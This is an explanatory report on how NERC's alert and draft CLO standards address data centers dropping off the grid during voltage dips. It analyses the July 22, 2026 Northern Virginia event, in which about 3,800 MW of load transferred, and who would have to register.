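A built site can differ from its design, so under Action 4 the Transmission Owner checks that the installed equipment and settings match the model, and that the model's response matches measurements. Before the campus first receives power, the owner and the developer agree on a checklist that covers switching, drawings, protection circuits and settings, remote monitoring, and the transformers and breakers. If the campus has generators that are not allowed to export power to the grid, the owner also tests the scheme that stops them from doing so. Afterwards, everyone confirms that they are working from the same diagrams and data, including a diagram of who is responsible for which equipment.

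NERC recommends testing the site at full load and at no load, with the computers installed and running. Taking 300 MW on and off the grid disturbs it, so the owner should first warn nearby power plants and other affected companies. The test may also have to wait, because large campuses often open in stages and this one might not reach 300 MW until years after its first servers start.

Where possible, the owner should also raise and lower the voltage by 10% and measure the current on each phase. Engineers can do this by changing the setting of the transformer that supplies the site. The result shows how the campus's demand depends on voltage, which is the exponent n in the traditional load equation:

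| Type of load | n | Demand at 0.9 p.u. | Current at 0.9 p.u. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant power, like most server power supplies | 0 | 300 MW | 111% of normal |
| Constant current | 1 | 270 MW | 100% of normal |
| Simple heater | 2 | 243 MW | 90% of normal |

If the campus's demand fell to 285 MW, n would be about 0.5. The test can also reveal equipment that is far too sensitive, such as the motor drives in Texas that tripped at 0.96 p.u.

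However, the test can't show how the campus would respond to a typical fault, because the voltage never goes below 0.9 p.u. and the UPS units usually transfer at about 0.7. A slow change of transformer setting also wouldn't trigger a counter designed to detect short, deep dips. To check those settings before a real fault occurs, a utility has to rely on the manufacturer's tests or an inspection of the controls. NERC lets the Transmission Owner's engineers decide which tests are feasible and accepts other ways to verify the same capability.

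### Recording faults and talking to the site

Action 6 asks Transmission Owners for both continuous recording at lower resolution and detailed recording that starts when something goes wrong. The first deep voltage dip after a data center campus opens will test it more thoroughly than the commissioning team could, but grid companies can learn from the dip only if somebody records it. Ordinary control-room systems read the power on a line every few seconds, so they can miss a 50-millisecond dip entirely. A device that reports 60 times a second takes three readings during such a dip, and a digital fault recorder captures the waveform itself.

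The owner can install the recorder together with the customer or get access to one the customer already has. NERC leaves the sampling rate and triggers to be set for each site, and the owner and the Reliability Coordinator decide which sites need a recorder. The owner should share the data with planners, coordinators and NERC when they need it for an investigation. The lack of recorders may be the easiest to fix of the gaps NERC found through the Level 2 alert, because a utility can usually put a recorder in its own substation at the end of the customer's line.

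Action 7 calls for direct communication between the campus and the companies that run the grid in real time. Operators should be able to give the site instructions by voice, through their control systems or in some other way to prevent an emergency. The initial loss of load happens too quickly for these instructions to stop it, but they are useful in the minutes that follow. In the example above, 54 MW of the campus's servers were still on backup power after the automatic return. An operator could ask the site to bring them back at 10 MW per minute, which would take a little over five minutes and give power plants time to increase their output. The operator would also learn immediately where the load had gone.

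The same line of communication can help before a fault. If a nearby transmission line is out for maintenance, the operator could ask the campus to postpone a training run or limit its power swings. NERC's Level 2 alert recommended that large customers comply with such instructions, but for now the campus has to comply only if its connection agreement or another rule requires it.

### When a change calls for a new study

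Three years after the campus opens, its owner switches it from cloud services to AI training. The contracted demand stays at 300 MW, and nobody builds a new line or transformer. A utility that watches only for growth would have no reason to review the campus again, even though the campus's demand may now swing by tens of megawatts every few seconds.

Action 3 is meant to catch changes at existing facilities. Two existing standards, FAC-001 and FAC-002, govern how new facilities connect to the transmission network. They also apply when an existing facility makes a "qualified change", a term each Planning Coordinator defines for itself. NERC asked coordinators to include in their definitions growth in a site's computational load, new settings or configurations in its electrical or computing equipment, and repurposing for a significantly different use, such as converting a data warehouse or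 cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility.

This action could have more legal effect than the others. A coordinator doesn't have to widen its definition, but if it does, the already enforceable standard FAC-002 requires planners to study the changes that the definition covers. However, the planners still depend on the customer to tell them about those changes.

Changes to settings are the hardest to handle. A technician can alter a UPS threshold in minutes, and a manufacturer's software update could change how many sites respond at once, without any construction. NERC gives no minimum size for a change, so coordinators must choose one. If every adjustment triggered a study, planners would be overwhelmed and owners might stop reporting adjustments. A workable definition would probably cover only changes that affect when the site disconnects from the grid, how much of it disconnects,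 or how it reconnects. For the campus, that would include removing the three-dip counter but not replacing a failed battery with an identical one.

### What the questionnaire measures

Nine of NERC's 33 questions went to every recipient, and most of those nine were about effort. For each action, a company chose "Low effort", "Significant effort" or "Cumbersome workload and effort", or answered that the action didn't apply to its role. Companies had to judge for themselves where significant effort became cumbersome. A single question about outside coordination covered all seven actions, so a company that needed a data center's help only for testing would give the same answer as one that needed it for everything.

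The other 24 questions covered current practice and plans, and companies could choose 2026, 2027, 2028 or "Beyond 2028" as the date for a change. Planners answered questions about Actions 1, 2 and 5, and Planning Coordinators also answered questions about Action 3. Transmission Owners answered questions about Actions 4, 5 and 6, and the three classes of operator answered questions about Action 7.

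Action 1 depends on Transmission Owners adding the planners' list to their connection requirements, but NERC did not ask them whether they had done so. The answer options also don't cover partial compliance. A Transmission Owner that performed every commissioning test except the voltage change had to choose between "Yes", which overstated its practice, and "No", which made it look as if it tested nothing. The question on Action 2 still refers to a company's "annual study process", although NERC had dropped the yearly interval from the action itself.

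Unlike the Level 2 questionnaire, this one didn't ask for models, the text of requirements or a list of large loads. NERC can count how many companies intend to act by a given year, but it can't tell from the answers alone how many megawatts of data centers those companies serve. It could combine the answers with the worksheets it collected a few months earlier.

NERC scheduled a webinar on the alert for July 8, less than four weeks before the August 3 deadline for answers. It does not appear to have published the answers as of early December 2026, although it reported on the answers to its Level 2 alert within about two months of that alert's deadline. The new answers probably had little influence on the first drafts of the mandatory standards, because those drafts were already open for comment later in August, according to a NERC announcement (2026). The drafts' titles cover much the same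 topics as the alert, including modeling data, communications, protection and disturbance monitoring.

### How much grid companies can do without the customer

Some of the actions need little or no help from data centers. A utility can record faults from its own substation and adjust its own relays and reclosing. A Planning Coordinator can rewrite its definition of a qualified change, and planners can study combined losses with pessimistic assumptions. But accurate models, tests at full load and better ride-through require information or work from the data center.

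For a new campus, the Transmission Owner can refuse to connect the site until the developer supplies the missing data. But the developer may not have it, because the settings might be known only to the UPS manufacturer, and a landlord who rents halls to several AI companies may not know what they will run. NERC anticipated part of this problem and allows planners to collect the data through another company. Manufacturers can supply typical ranges, but Odunlami and Netto note that these may not match an individual site.

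Another way to find the settings of a site that is already running is to estimate them from recordings of its voltage and power during past disturbances, using a method developed by Odunlami and Netto. One recording is usually not enough. Suppose the voltage falls steadily from 1.0 p.u. by 0.1 p.u. every tenth of a second, and the site disconnects 0.4 seconds after the fall begins. The site might have a threshold of 0.8 p.u. and a delay of 0.2 seconds, or a threshold of 0.7 p.u. and a delay of 0.1 seconds. A recording of a second dip, half as fast, would show which is right, because the site would disconnect after 0.6 seconds with the first settings and 0.7 seconds with the second.

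The researchers proved that two disturbances with different slopes resolve this ambiguity in general, and they recovered the main settings of a simulated data center. They have not yet done so with recordings from a real data center, where noise and several kinds of equipment behind one meter would make the task harder. The method also works only after the site has disconnected at least once, and a utility would prefer to know the settings before that happens. Any later change to the equipment would make the estimate out of date.

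Better information still wouldn't keep the campus on the grid. If the planner finds that the campus's UPS units transfer too early, the utility can strengthen the network or limit how much more load it connects nearby, but either can cost far more than changing the settings. Only the owner can change them, and the owner of an existing site may have no contractual duty to do so and little to gain from it. Manufacturers' warranties and tenants' needs may also limit what the owner is willing to change. In such cases, the most a grid company can achieve under the alert is to know how much load it could lose and prepare its operators for that loss.

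## What happened in Virginia on July 22, 2026?

Eleven weeks after NERC issued the alert, a single fault on a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop about 3,800 MW of demand. It was the largest load transfer PJM had ever experienced. The losses in July 2024 and February 2025 had been about 1,500 MW each. Most of the public evidence comes from slides that Wharton and engineers from Dominion presented to PJM's Operating Committee on August 6, and Dominion labeled its findings preliminary.

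### A conductor comes loose

At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on line 2031, which runs between the Round Table and Enterprise substations, slipped out of the metal sleeve that gripped it at a tower where the conductors end. Each phase of the line has two conductors side by side. Dominion's apparent explanation is that incorrectly tightened bolts on a nearby connection had made the sleeve overheat. Its crews then inspected the line's remaining bolts and X-rayed the sleeves on the other phases, and found nothing wrong.

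The failure caused a short circuit between two phases just outside Round Table. The line's protection cleared the fault in two to three cycles, or 33 to 50 milliseconds, and again after every reclosing attempt. According to PJM, no relay misoperated and no breaker stuck. Dominion noted that one data center fed current back into the fault during three attempts, but didn't explain how in its slides.

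| Time (a.m.) | Seconds after the fault | Event in Dominion's timeline |
|---|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | 0 | The line opens, recloses almost at once and opens again |
| 7:56:10 | 1 | Three capacitor banks switch off |
| 7:56:15 | 6 | Operators receive abnormal-voltage alarms |
| 7:56:25 | 16 | The Round Table end recloses and reopens |
| 7:56:30 | 21 | The Enterprise end recloses and reopens |
| 7:56:33 | 24 | First loss of load, 2,970 MW |
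| 7:57:25 | 76 | The Round Table end recloses for the last time and locks out |
| 7:57:30 | 81 | The Enterprise end does the same |
| 7:57:40 | 91 | Second loss of load, 1,099 MW; a fourth capacitor bank switches off |
| 7:57:54 and 7:58:14 | 105 and 125 | Two more capacitor banks switch off |
| 7:59:05 and 7:59:55 | 176 and 226 | Two reactors switch on |

### Why the load left in two steps

The reclosing sequence was almost identical to the one in July 2024, when the third dip came 16 seconds after the first and the last two came at 76 and 82 seconds. Dominion was evidently still using the same delays on this line. A data center that locks out after three dips within a minute would have reached its limit at 7:56:25, eight seconds before Dominion recorded the first loss.

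Dip counters are therefore a likely cause of the first loss. Dominion's conclusion that load left "during the reclosing events" fits this, but neither company mentions counters in its slides. The only likely cause Wharton's slides give for the transfer is the data centers' "voltage ride-through performance".

Some load probably disconnected before the time Dominion gives for the loss. Three capacitor banks switched off one second after the fault, too soon for an operator to have acted, so the voltage was probably already high. Ting Labs, which sells grid monitoring based on 1.4 million home sensors, also puts the start of the disturbance at 7:56:09 and describes the loss of load as instantaneous. Many UPS units may have switched to battery at the first dip, as they normally do, and then stayed on battery after the third. Dominion's time may also be a little late, since ordinary control-room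 readings arrive only every few seconds.

PJM attributes the second loss to high voltage caused by the first. Dominion's timeline allows for another cause, because the line reclosed twice in the 15 seconds before the second loss. But PJM's readings suggest a different order of events. Demand across its whole territory fell from 99,984 MW at 7:55:40 to 96,205 MW at 7:56:45, so nearly all of the load was already gone 55 seconds before Dominion's time for the second loss.

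If PJM's times are right, the last two reclosing attempts came too late to contribute, which makes PJM's explanation more convincing. The additional dips could have contributed if Dominion's times are right. The two companies may also have recorded different things, such as when demand changed and when an alarm reached the control room. High-speed recordings from Dominion's meters at the data centers' connection points could settle the question.

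Dominion planned to complete a formal root-cause analysis in September, but it does not appear to have published one as of early December. The slides mention the analysis alongside the failed sleeve, so it may explain only why the line broke, not why the data centers disconnected. NERC does not appear to have published a review of the event either. Its review of the July 2024 event took about six months, so a review of this one at a similar pace would be finished in January 2027.

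### Why the published totals differ

McLaughlin gave the earliest figure, reporting for Reuters on the day of the event that more than 3 gigawatts had gone offline, about 3% of PJM's demand. Later figures are higher and more precise.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| More than 3,000 MW | PJM's operations data on the day |
| About 3,800 MW | The fall in demand across all of PJM, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, which is 3,779 MW |
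| 3,869 MW | The fall in demand in Dominion's zone, from 17,448 to 13,579 MW |
| 4,069 MW | The sum of Dominion's two steps, 2,970 and 1,099 MW |

The first figure is a lower bound, and some sources kept citing it after PJM published a better one. Henry, for example, gives roughly 3,000 MW.

The PJM and Dominion totals cover different areas, which partly explains the small 90 MW difference between them. PJM's figure includes tens of thousands of megawatts of unrelated demand, which changes from second to second. Some of that demand also rises when frequency or voltage rises, which hides part of the loss. For example, if the other 96,000 MW grew by 1% for every 1% increase in frequency, the frequency rise that morning would have added about 150 MW.

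The two steps add up to 200 MW more than Dominion's own total. Some of the load lost in the first step may have returned before the second, in which case the sum overstates how much was missing at any one time. The best estimate of the net loss is therefore about 3,800 or 3,900 MW.

The lost load was 3.8% of PJM's demand, as Utility Dive noted, but 22% of demand in Dominion's zone. It came from two clusters of data centers, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, whose highest recorded demands are 4,248 and 2,186 MW. The loss equals 60% of those peaks combined. The clusters may not peak at the same time, and both may have been below their peaks that morning, so the share of running load that left the grid may have been higher.

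### Where the surplus power went

When the data centers dropped off the grid, power plants in PJM were still generating the electricity they had been using, and most of the surplus flowed to neighboring grids. PJM's net exports rose from 2,119 MW at 7:56:15 to 5,304 MW at 7:56:45. That increase of 3,185 MW is about 84% of the fall in PJM's demand.

Grid operators measure such an imbalance with the area control error (ACE), which tells each balancing authority how far its own generation is from what it should be. Leaving out minor corrections, and with the signs arranged so that a surplus is positive, it is

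ACE = (actual exports − scheduled exports) + β × (frequency − 60 Hz) / 0.1 Hz

where β is a setting, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz, for how strongly the area's generators and customers respond to a change in frequency.

The second term, which depends on frequency, shows which area has the problem. When frequency rises, generators everywhere automatically reduce their output. A neighbor's exports therefore fall below schedule, but the frequency term roughly offsets the drop, so the neighbor's ACE stays near zero. In the area that lost the load, exports rise, and the frequency term adds back the output that the area's own generators have already cut, so its ACE is close to the original loss.

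PJM's ACE rose from −246 MW, a slight shortage, at 7:55:45 to +3,928 MW a minute later. If the schedule didn't change, higher exports account for 3,185 MW of this 4,174 MW increase, which leaves about 1,000 MW for the frequency term. The total increase is somewhat larger than the load that left the grid, which is unsurprising because β is an estimate and the readings come from slightly different moments.

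When an operator's ACE is too high or too low, NERC's standard BAL-001-2 gives the operator 30 minutes to bring it back within a limit, which tightens as frequency moves away from 60 Hz. PJM did so within nine minutes, by 8:06, after ordering power plants to reduce their output. Data centers were returning to the grid during the same half hour, so their added demand may have helped.

### Why frequency rose less than the simple estimate

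Frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, so the earlier estimate of a 0.14 to 0.16 Hz rise was between half and three-quarters too high.

The July 2024 event offers a better yardstick, because it was also a loss of load and not a loss of generation. Scaling up its frequency rise in proportion gives

0.047 Hz × 3,800 / 1,500 ≈ 0.119 Hz

This is still about 30% too high. Using only the first loss of 2,970 MW gives 0.093 Hz, almost exactly what PJM measured. That would make sense if the second loss came a minute later, as in Dominion's timeline, because generators would already have been cutting their output by then.

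The close match is weak evidence for Dominion's timing because the interconnection's response varies severalfold between events, and frequency may not have been exactly 60 Hz when the line failed. If it started at 59.98 Hz, for example, the rise was 0.112 Hz, which is closer to the figure for the full loss.

### What happened to voltage

Ting Labs recorded deep voltage dips across much of Northern Virginia and Maryland during the fault and, probably, during the reclosing attempts. Its sensors then recorded higher voltage over a wider area after the load dropped off the grid. The large changes were mostly in those two states, but Ting Labs measured small increases as far away as the western edge of the interconnection.

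Dominion's operators and automatic equipment brought the voltage down. Six capacitor banks were off within about two minutes, and two reactors were on within four. The banks went off faster than in July 2024, partly because relays disconnected some of them automatically.

Bob Marshall, chief executive of Ting Labs, told McLaughlin that customers in Northern Virginia had reported flickering lights and noises from air conditioners and refrigerators. The short circuit itself probably caused much of this, because a fault of 28,800 amperes would have dimmed lights nearby even if every data center had stayed connected.

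Ting Labs also estimates that the event affected 238 million people, roughly the number living where its sensors could detect the disturbance. Few of them would have noticed a frequency change of less than 0.1 Hz.

### How the load returned

Dominion said customers moved their load back to the grid within 30 minutes. This was much faster than after the first two large events, but slower than after some of the smaller events since. Spread evenly over that time, 3,869 MW is about 130 MW a minute, which a system as large as PJM can follow.

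Dominion doesn't explain in its slides why the load returned faster than in 2024. Data center staff may have learned to reconnect sooner, or more of the affected sites may have had equipment that reconnects automatically after a delay. The cause matters for the next event because automatic reconnection could bring back much more load at once.

### How officials judged it

On July 22, PJM told Reuters that the event had not affected its reliability. In August, PJM wrote that the grid "did not experience significant reliability impacts" but did experience a high imbalance and large swings in voltage and frequency. In September, the American Public Power Association summarized PJM as saying there had been no "unresolvable" impacts. PJM's account of the outcome did not change, but the wording became more cautious.

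Officials were more critical of the data centers. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said they "should not disconnect from the grid" after a normally cleared fault and were doing so too early. Ed Baine, who runs Dominion's utilities, told investors that Dominion typically expects data centers to ride through momentary faults, according to Baxtel, a data center news and listings site. At a PJM meeting in September, David Souder, who heads PJM's system operations, called this type of operation "unsustainable".

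Souder described the event as the third of its kind in two years. That count appears to include only the largest events, since Dominion's Katelynn Vance had told NERC's February conference about other losses of 500 MW or more.

These judgments are compatible, because PJM was well within its limits on July 22 and its officials were worried mainly about the trend. According to Ting Labs, a senior PJM operations executive had publicly asked after the earlier events what would happen if 3 or 5 GW dropped off the grid at once. The July event showed what happens when almost 4 GW drops off on a morning when the rest of the grid is healthy. Shalin Savalia, the Amazon engineer, took a similar view in Power Magazine, writing that the grid absorbed the loss but "should not have had to".

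The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, was more alarmed, arguing that most fluctuations resolve within seconds and that one lasting nearly ten minutes could set off cascading disturbances. Duration alone is a poor measure of that risk, and the size of the voltage and frequency swings is a better guide to whether other equipment might disconnect. Ting Labs found that the strongest effects lasted about two minutes, and much of the remaining time was spent on the routine work of turning down power plants.

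### What the event means for the alert

The event closely matched NERC's warning. A routine fault cleared correctly, and a large amount of computational load dropped off the grid before anyone could respond. Brian Starling, who directs Dominion's control center, said the load dropped without warning. Neither company's presentation mentioned any study predicting a loss of this size. Action 2 of the alert addresses that gap.

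Even so, the event does not show whether the Essential Actions work. It came 12 days before companies had to report on them, and companies could still answer that they planned to make changes in 2028 or later. A utility that started on the day the alert arrived still could not have modeled, tested and adjusted dozens of existing sites in 11 weeks.

The event also appears to fall outside the alert's one firm performance target, in Action 5, because the target excludes load that customers disconnect themselves. On the evidence so far, Dominion could have fully met the target even though this was the largest load transfer in PJM's history.

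Planners who followed Action 1 could also have underestimated the loss, because PERC1's weakness with single-phase faults extends to short circuits between two phases, like this one. The voltage between those two phases falls the most. If it falls to half its normal value at a data center some distance away, the positive-sequence voltage is approximately

1 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.75 p.u.

With a typical threshold of 0.7 p.u., the model would keep that data center on the grid, but a UPS that monitors each pair of phases would measure 0.5 p.u. and switch to its battery.

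Dominion's six-dip rule, which Egan and Choi summarize in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (2026), is more directly relevant than the alert. None of the July dips lasted longer than those the rule covers, so a site that met the rule should have stayed connected. The August slides don't show how many of the disconnected sites were subject to it. If most of them had connected before the rule existed, the main problem is how to change older sites. If many were already subject to it, Dominion also has a problem with testing or enforcement.

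## Which binding rules have followed?

No new federal rule on how data centers behave during grid disturbances was in force in early December 2026. NERC had drafted three Reliability Standards that would apply directly to data centers, and they had passed an industry ballot. NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, as Patel reported, and FERC does not appear to have ruled on them. If FERC approves the standards, large data centers could be fined for withholding information that grid companies need. But they won't have to stay connected during a voltage dip, because NERC has left that to a later standard.

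| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 18, 2026 | NERC's Standards Committee accepts a request for a standard and appoints a drafting team |
| March 20 | NERC tells FERC that it intends to file standards by the end of the year |
| April 1 | NERC publishes draft registration criteria |
| July 16 | FERC orders NERC to file by December 31 |
| August 19 | NERC publishes draft standards and revised registration criteria |
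| September 9–18 | Companies vote in the initial ballots |
| By October 15 | The standards pass their final ballot |
| November | NERC submits its proposals to FERC |
| March 1, 2027 | NERC's plan for further standards is due |

### From NERC's promise to FERC's order

In October 2025, the US Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider changing how large customers connect to the transmission network. In a March 20, 2026 letter in that proceeding, NERC told FERC that it intended to file initial standards and registration criteria by the end of the year and expected more standards to follow in 2027.

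NERC could have missed that date without breaking any rule. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on July 16, changed this by requiring NERC to file the standards by December 31, 2026. FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It also required a work plan for the next round by March 1, 2027, though it did not expect the plan to be comprehensive. FERC directed NERC to revise the registration criteria too, but only "expects" them by the same date as the standards. This slightly weaker wording matters little in practice, since a standard for data center owners binds nobody until NERC has a class in which to register them.

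FERC issued the order six days before the record loss in Virginia, so it relied on earlier evidence. It wrote that computational loads had "caused or contributed to the instability" of the bulk power system, and cited NERC's reviews of the July 2024 event and the Texas mines. FERC's claim is stronger than NERC's own judgment of the 2024 event, which was that neither voltage nor frequency had risen far enough to endanger the grid.

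FERC imposed nothing directly on data centers, as Wilson, Li and Grostefon (2026) point out in a law firm's summary, *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads*. Section 215 lets FERC order a standard and set a deadline for it, but not write the standard itself.

### How a draft becomes a binding standard

A new standard starts with a Standard Authorization Request, which describes a problem and the scope of a possible rule. If the Standards Committee accepts it, a drafting team writes the text and publishes it for comment, and companies vote on it. They vote in segments such as transmission owners, generators and large electricity users. A corporate group gets one vote in each segment, according to NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026).

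NERC weights the votes so that a segment with many members can't swamp the others:

approval = sum of (weight × share voting yes) / sum of weights

Data center companies could vote on the new rules but could not easily block them, because votes are weighted by segment. A segment with ten or more voters has a weight of 1. In a smaller segment, each voter adds 0.1. A draft needs two-thirds approval, and three-quarters of the ballot pool must take part. Suppose six segments with a weight of 1 each vote 80% in favor, while four data center companies are the only voters in the segment for large users and all vote against. Approval is then (6 × 0.8) / 6.4, or 75%, and the draft passes.

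They also had only 15 days after NERC published the drafts to secure a vote. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber warned in *NERC Computational Load Registration* (2026) that companies had to join the ballot pool by September 3. In an August letter that cited the July event in Virginia, NERC's chief executive, James Robb, asked the heads of companies to review their positions personally and to stress the urgency of passing the drafts on the first ballot.

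Ampyx Cyber observed that this schedule assumed NERC could draft, ballot and file an adequate answer within four months. Drafting had started earlier. The timetable in PJM's *Project 2026-02 Computational Load* (2026) called for an initial draft by June 1 and a nearly final one by July 16, which turned out to be the day of FERC's order. The formal comment period was 30 days, which was short for companies that had never been subject to NERC's standards.

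The standards had passed their final ballot by October 15 (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*). NERC normally holds a final ballot only after an earlier one has succeeded and the drafting team plans no more substantive changes. The initial ballots had closed less than four weeks before, so the drafts probably passed in that first round. The August texts are therefore likely to be close to what NERC filed. NERC's board has to adopt standards before they go to FERC, so it must have adopted these between mid-October and the November filing.

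Registration criteria are part of NERC's Rules of Procedure, which NERC changes through public comment, a board decision and FERC approval, without an industry ballot. Companies could therefore vote on the requirements for registered data centers but not on the criteria for registration.

If FERC approves the standards, each will take effect on the dates in its implementation plan. NERC wrote three plans, so the standards can start at different times. Thomas Brinckman of CenterPoint Energy, a Houston utility, estimated that FERC would approve the standards in the first quarter of 2027 (Brinckman (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Standards*). ERCOT's Eric Meier told Texas companies to prepare for implementation beginning in 2027 (Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*).

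### What the standards would require

The drafting team aimed for requirements that would reduce the risk most and that it could finish in 2026. According to Meier, it focused on processes, reused existing language and left out technical details that were still changing or might vary by region. It drew on 12 standards already in force.

| Standard | What a data center would have to do | What grid companies would have to do |
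|---|---|---|
| CLO-001: interconnection, studies and model data | Cooperate with studies, supply data and show that its model matches its equipment | Set connection requirements, study new and changed sites, and specify the data they need |
| CLO-002: operating data and communications | Supply operating data, maintain a working line to operators and follow their instructions | Specify the operating data and maintain their end of the line |
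| CLO-003: protection and disturbance monitoring | Record breaker operations and have a process for protection settings | Record disturbances where they own the site's main transformer |
| FAC-001 and FAC-002: changes to existing standards | Nothing new | Apply CLO-001 to data centers in place of these general standards |

Under CLO-001, planners must study every new site and every qualified change, and each Planning Coordinator must publish its definition of a qualified change. Data center owners must supply the settings that determine when a site trips, how it rides through a disturbance and how it recovers. Those settings would presumably include a counter that disconnects the site after three dips, so planners should no longer have to guess whether one exists. Owners must also report what share of the site's equipment is IT and how they expect to use it.

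Owners must update the data at least every 13 months, as well as after commissioning and after any qualified change. These extra updates don't postpone the next routine one. If an owner makes a routine update in January 2028 and reports a qualified change in October, the next routine update is still due by February 2029. If a technician alters a UPS setting in a way that the Planning Coordinator hasn't defined as a qualified change, planners might not learn of it for up to 13 months.

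Owners must also document that the site-specific settings in their model represent the equipment in service. This applies to sites already running, where the alert gave utilities little leverage. However, owners don't have to compare the model's predictions with recordings of a real disturbance, so a model could pass and still mislead planners. For example, PERC1 could have all the right voltage thresholds and delays but omit the effect of repeated dips.

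CLO-002 would give grid operators authority that the alert could not. It would make following an operator's instructions a federal obligation, whatever the connection agreement says, and require the site's staff to be trained in handling spoken instructions. TOP-001, one of the standards it draws on, excuses a company when an instruction is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal, or would violate equipment limits. CLO-002 probably has a similar exception. An operator could use this authority to control how quickly load returns after a disturbance, but not to prevent the initial loss of load.

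CLO-003 requires the owner of the main transformer that supplies a site, whether the data center or a utility, to install recorders that monitor each of the three phases. One type captures faults in detail and another tracks slower disturbances, such as power swings. Data center owners must also record when their circuit breakers open and close. All the devices need synchronized clocks, which would have helped in July 2026, when PJM's and Dominion's accounts of the second loss differed by almost a minute.

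The protection part of CLO-003 is weaker. An owner must establish a process for developing new and revised "Protection System" settings, but the standard doesn't specify what the settings should be. In NERC's glossary, "Protection System" refers to relays and the circuits that work with them to open breakers. The controls inside a UPS may not count as part of one, even though they caused much of the trouble in Virginia.

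The changes to FAC-001 and FAC-002 are mostly administrative. Those standards already cover the connection of "end-user facilities", and NERC would remove data centers from that term. Brinckman explains that without the change, a utility could face two penalties for one failure. The change could create a loophole, because NERC's proposed definition of a "Computational Load Site" has no minimum size. A 30 MW data center would fit the definition even though its owner would not have to register. If planners' duties under CLO-001 covered only registered sites, neither set of standards would govern that data center's connection.

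### Who would have to register

Federal rules require every "user, owner and operator" of the bulk power system to register with NERC (Henry and Quigley 2026, *Texas RE Update*). Because this includes users, NERC can regulate a customer that owns no power lines or generators. Some data center companies may already belong on the registry. One that owns a large on-site power plant, for example, could be a Generator Owner. But that role would make the company responsible only for the power plant, not for how its servers respond to a voltage dip.

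Between April and August, NERC considerably changed its idea of who else should register. One comparison is ERCOT's definition of a large load, which Texas also wrote into state law in 2025.

| | NERC's April draft | NERC's August draft | ERCOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum demand | 20 MW | 50 MW | 75 MW |
| Minimum voltage | 60 kV | 100 kV | None |
| Type of site | Any with at least about 1 MW of computing load | Sites that primarily contain IT infrastructure | Any large load, including factories |
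| Who registers with NERC | A single Computational Load Entity | A Computational Load Owner and a Computational Load Operator | Not applicable |

NERC (2026) attributed the revisions to comments on the April draft. Most of the revisions narrowed its scope. Read literally, the April draft could have covered a 60 MW factory with a 1 MW server room, while the August draft covers only sites used mainly for computing.

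The split into owner and operator follows NERC's practice for power plants and transmission lines, and it makes sense because one company often owns a data center and another runs it. Under the proposed standards, the owner would generally be responsible for equipment, settings and models, and the operator for communication with the control room. A company that does both would register as both. Rented data centers could be harder to classify. A landlord may run the UPS and cooling while a tenant decides when to start a training run, and NERC defines the operator only as the entity that "operates" the site. If the landlord registers, it may need new lease terms to obtain the information that CLO-001 requires.

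NERC worded the threshold to be hard to avoid. It adds up the demand at a single location "from one or more points of connection", so a developer could not avoid it by supplying a 90 MW campus through three 30 MW connections. It also refers to the voltage of the equipment that supplies the site, so a data center that receives 34.5 kV from a utility substation on a 230 kV line would probably count. CLO-003 allows for this arrangement by giving duties to utilities that own the main transformer.

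### How much the threshold leaves out

Brinckman presented estimates based on NERC's alerts and a commercial database. Data centers in the United States had 41,827 MW of active load, and another 37,675 MW was due by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502 MW. The 50 MW and 100 kV thresholds would cover 68,228 MW of that total, or 86%. A 75 MW threshold would cover 63,960 MW, or 80%.

About 11,300 MW would fall outside the August criteria. That is nearly three times the load that left the grid in Virginia in July 2026, though it is spread across the country. Almost half of the total had yet to open, so the estimate also depends on developers' schedules. If the largest campuses open late, the share outside the rules will exceed 14% for a while.

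The best argument for a lower threshold is that the danger comes from clusters of data centers. The 1,500 MW lost in July 2024 came from about 60 load points, an average of 25 MW each. Some of those points were probably parts of larger campuses, which would now count as single sites. But ten neighboring 40 MW data centers with different owners could drop 400 MW together, and none would have to register. Dharmawardena notes that NERC's registration process allows exceptions. These might be a way to include small sites in a crowded area.

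However, a small site needs much the same recorders, model documentation and staff training as a large one, but contributes far less to the risk. Under the August criteria, Texas sites between 50 and 75 MW would also meet NERC's size threshold but not ERCOT's. Raising NERC's threshold to 75 MW would remove that mismatch and exempt about 4,300 MW from the rules. This seems unwise while clusters of data centers are still dropping off the grid, and 50 MW is a reasonable compromise for rules that mostly concern information. A ride-through requirement might justify a lower threshold for new sites, whose owners can choose suitable equipment from the start.

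Like the alert, the new standards leave out factories, so the owner of a 200 MW arc furnace would have no duties under them. This exclusion is harder to justify on engineering grounds alone, because such a furnace can cause power swings.

### Why ride-through has to wait

None of the three standards limits how much load a data center may drop or how long it may stay off. A site could disclose its settings, verify its model, install recorders and answer every call from the control room, and still switch to diesel generators at the third dip. If the standards had been in force on July 22, 2026, the same 3,800 MW could have disconnected without any data center violating them. But planners would have had a better chance of predicting the loss, which is the main immediate benefit of this first phase.

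In its order, FERC accepted a phased approach, asking for measures that could reduce the risk soon and be refined later. A practical argument for phasing is that engineers need to know what existing equipment can tolerate before they set a nationwide minimum, and CLO-001 would help collect that information. But NERC had been gathering evidence about data centers since 2024, and Meier reported that both NERC's board and FERC wanted a ride-through proposal as soon as possible.

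NERC's working group on large loads has drafted a request for a standard that would set minimum requirements for how these loads perform during voltage and frequency disturbances and how they return to normal consumption afterward. NERC took comments on the request from August 26 to September 24, according to Mali (2026) in *Reliability Compliance Update*. The drafting team would have to decide where to measure a site's performance, how to treat cooling equipment, and how much time to give sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements.

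The group planned two more requests by the end of 2026. One would require data centers to report unexpected disconnections and investigate their causes, and would also require tests of models against real events. The other would require planners and operators to study what happens when clusters of data centers disconnect and reconnect. The alert already recommends such studies under Action 2, but CLO-001 only requires studies of individual sites as they connect or change. Cluster studies, one of the alert's most useful steps, therefore remain voluntary for now unless an existing standard such as TPL-001 requires them.

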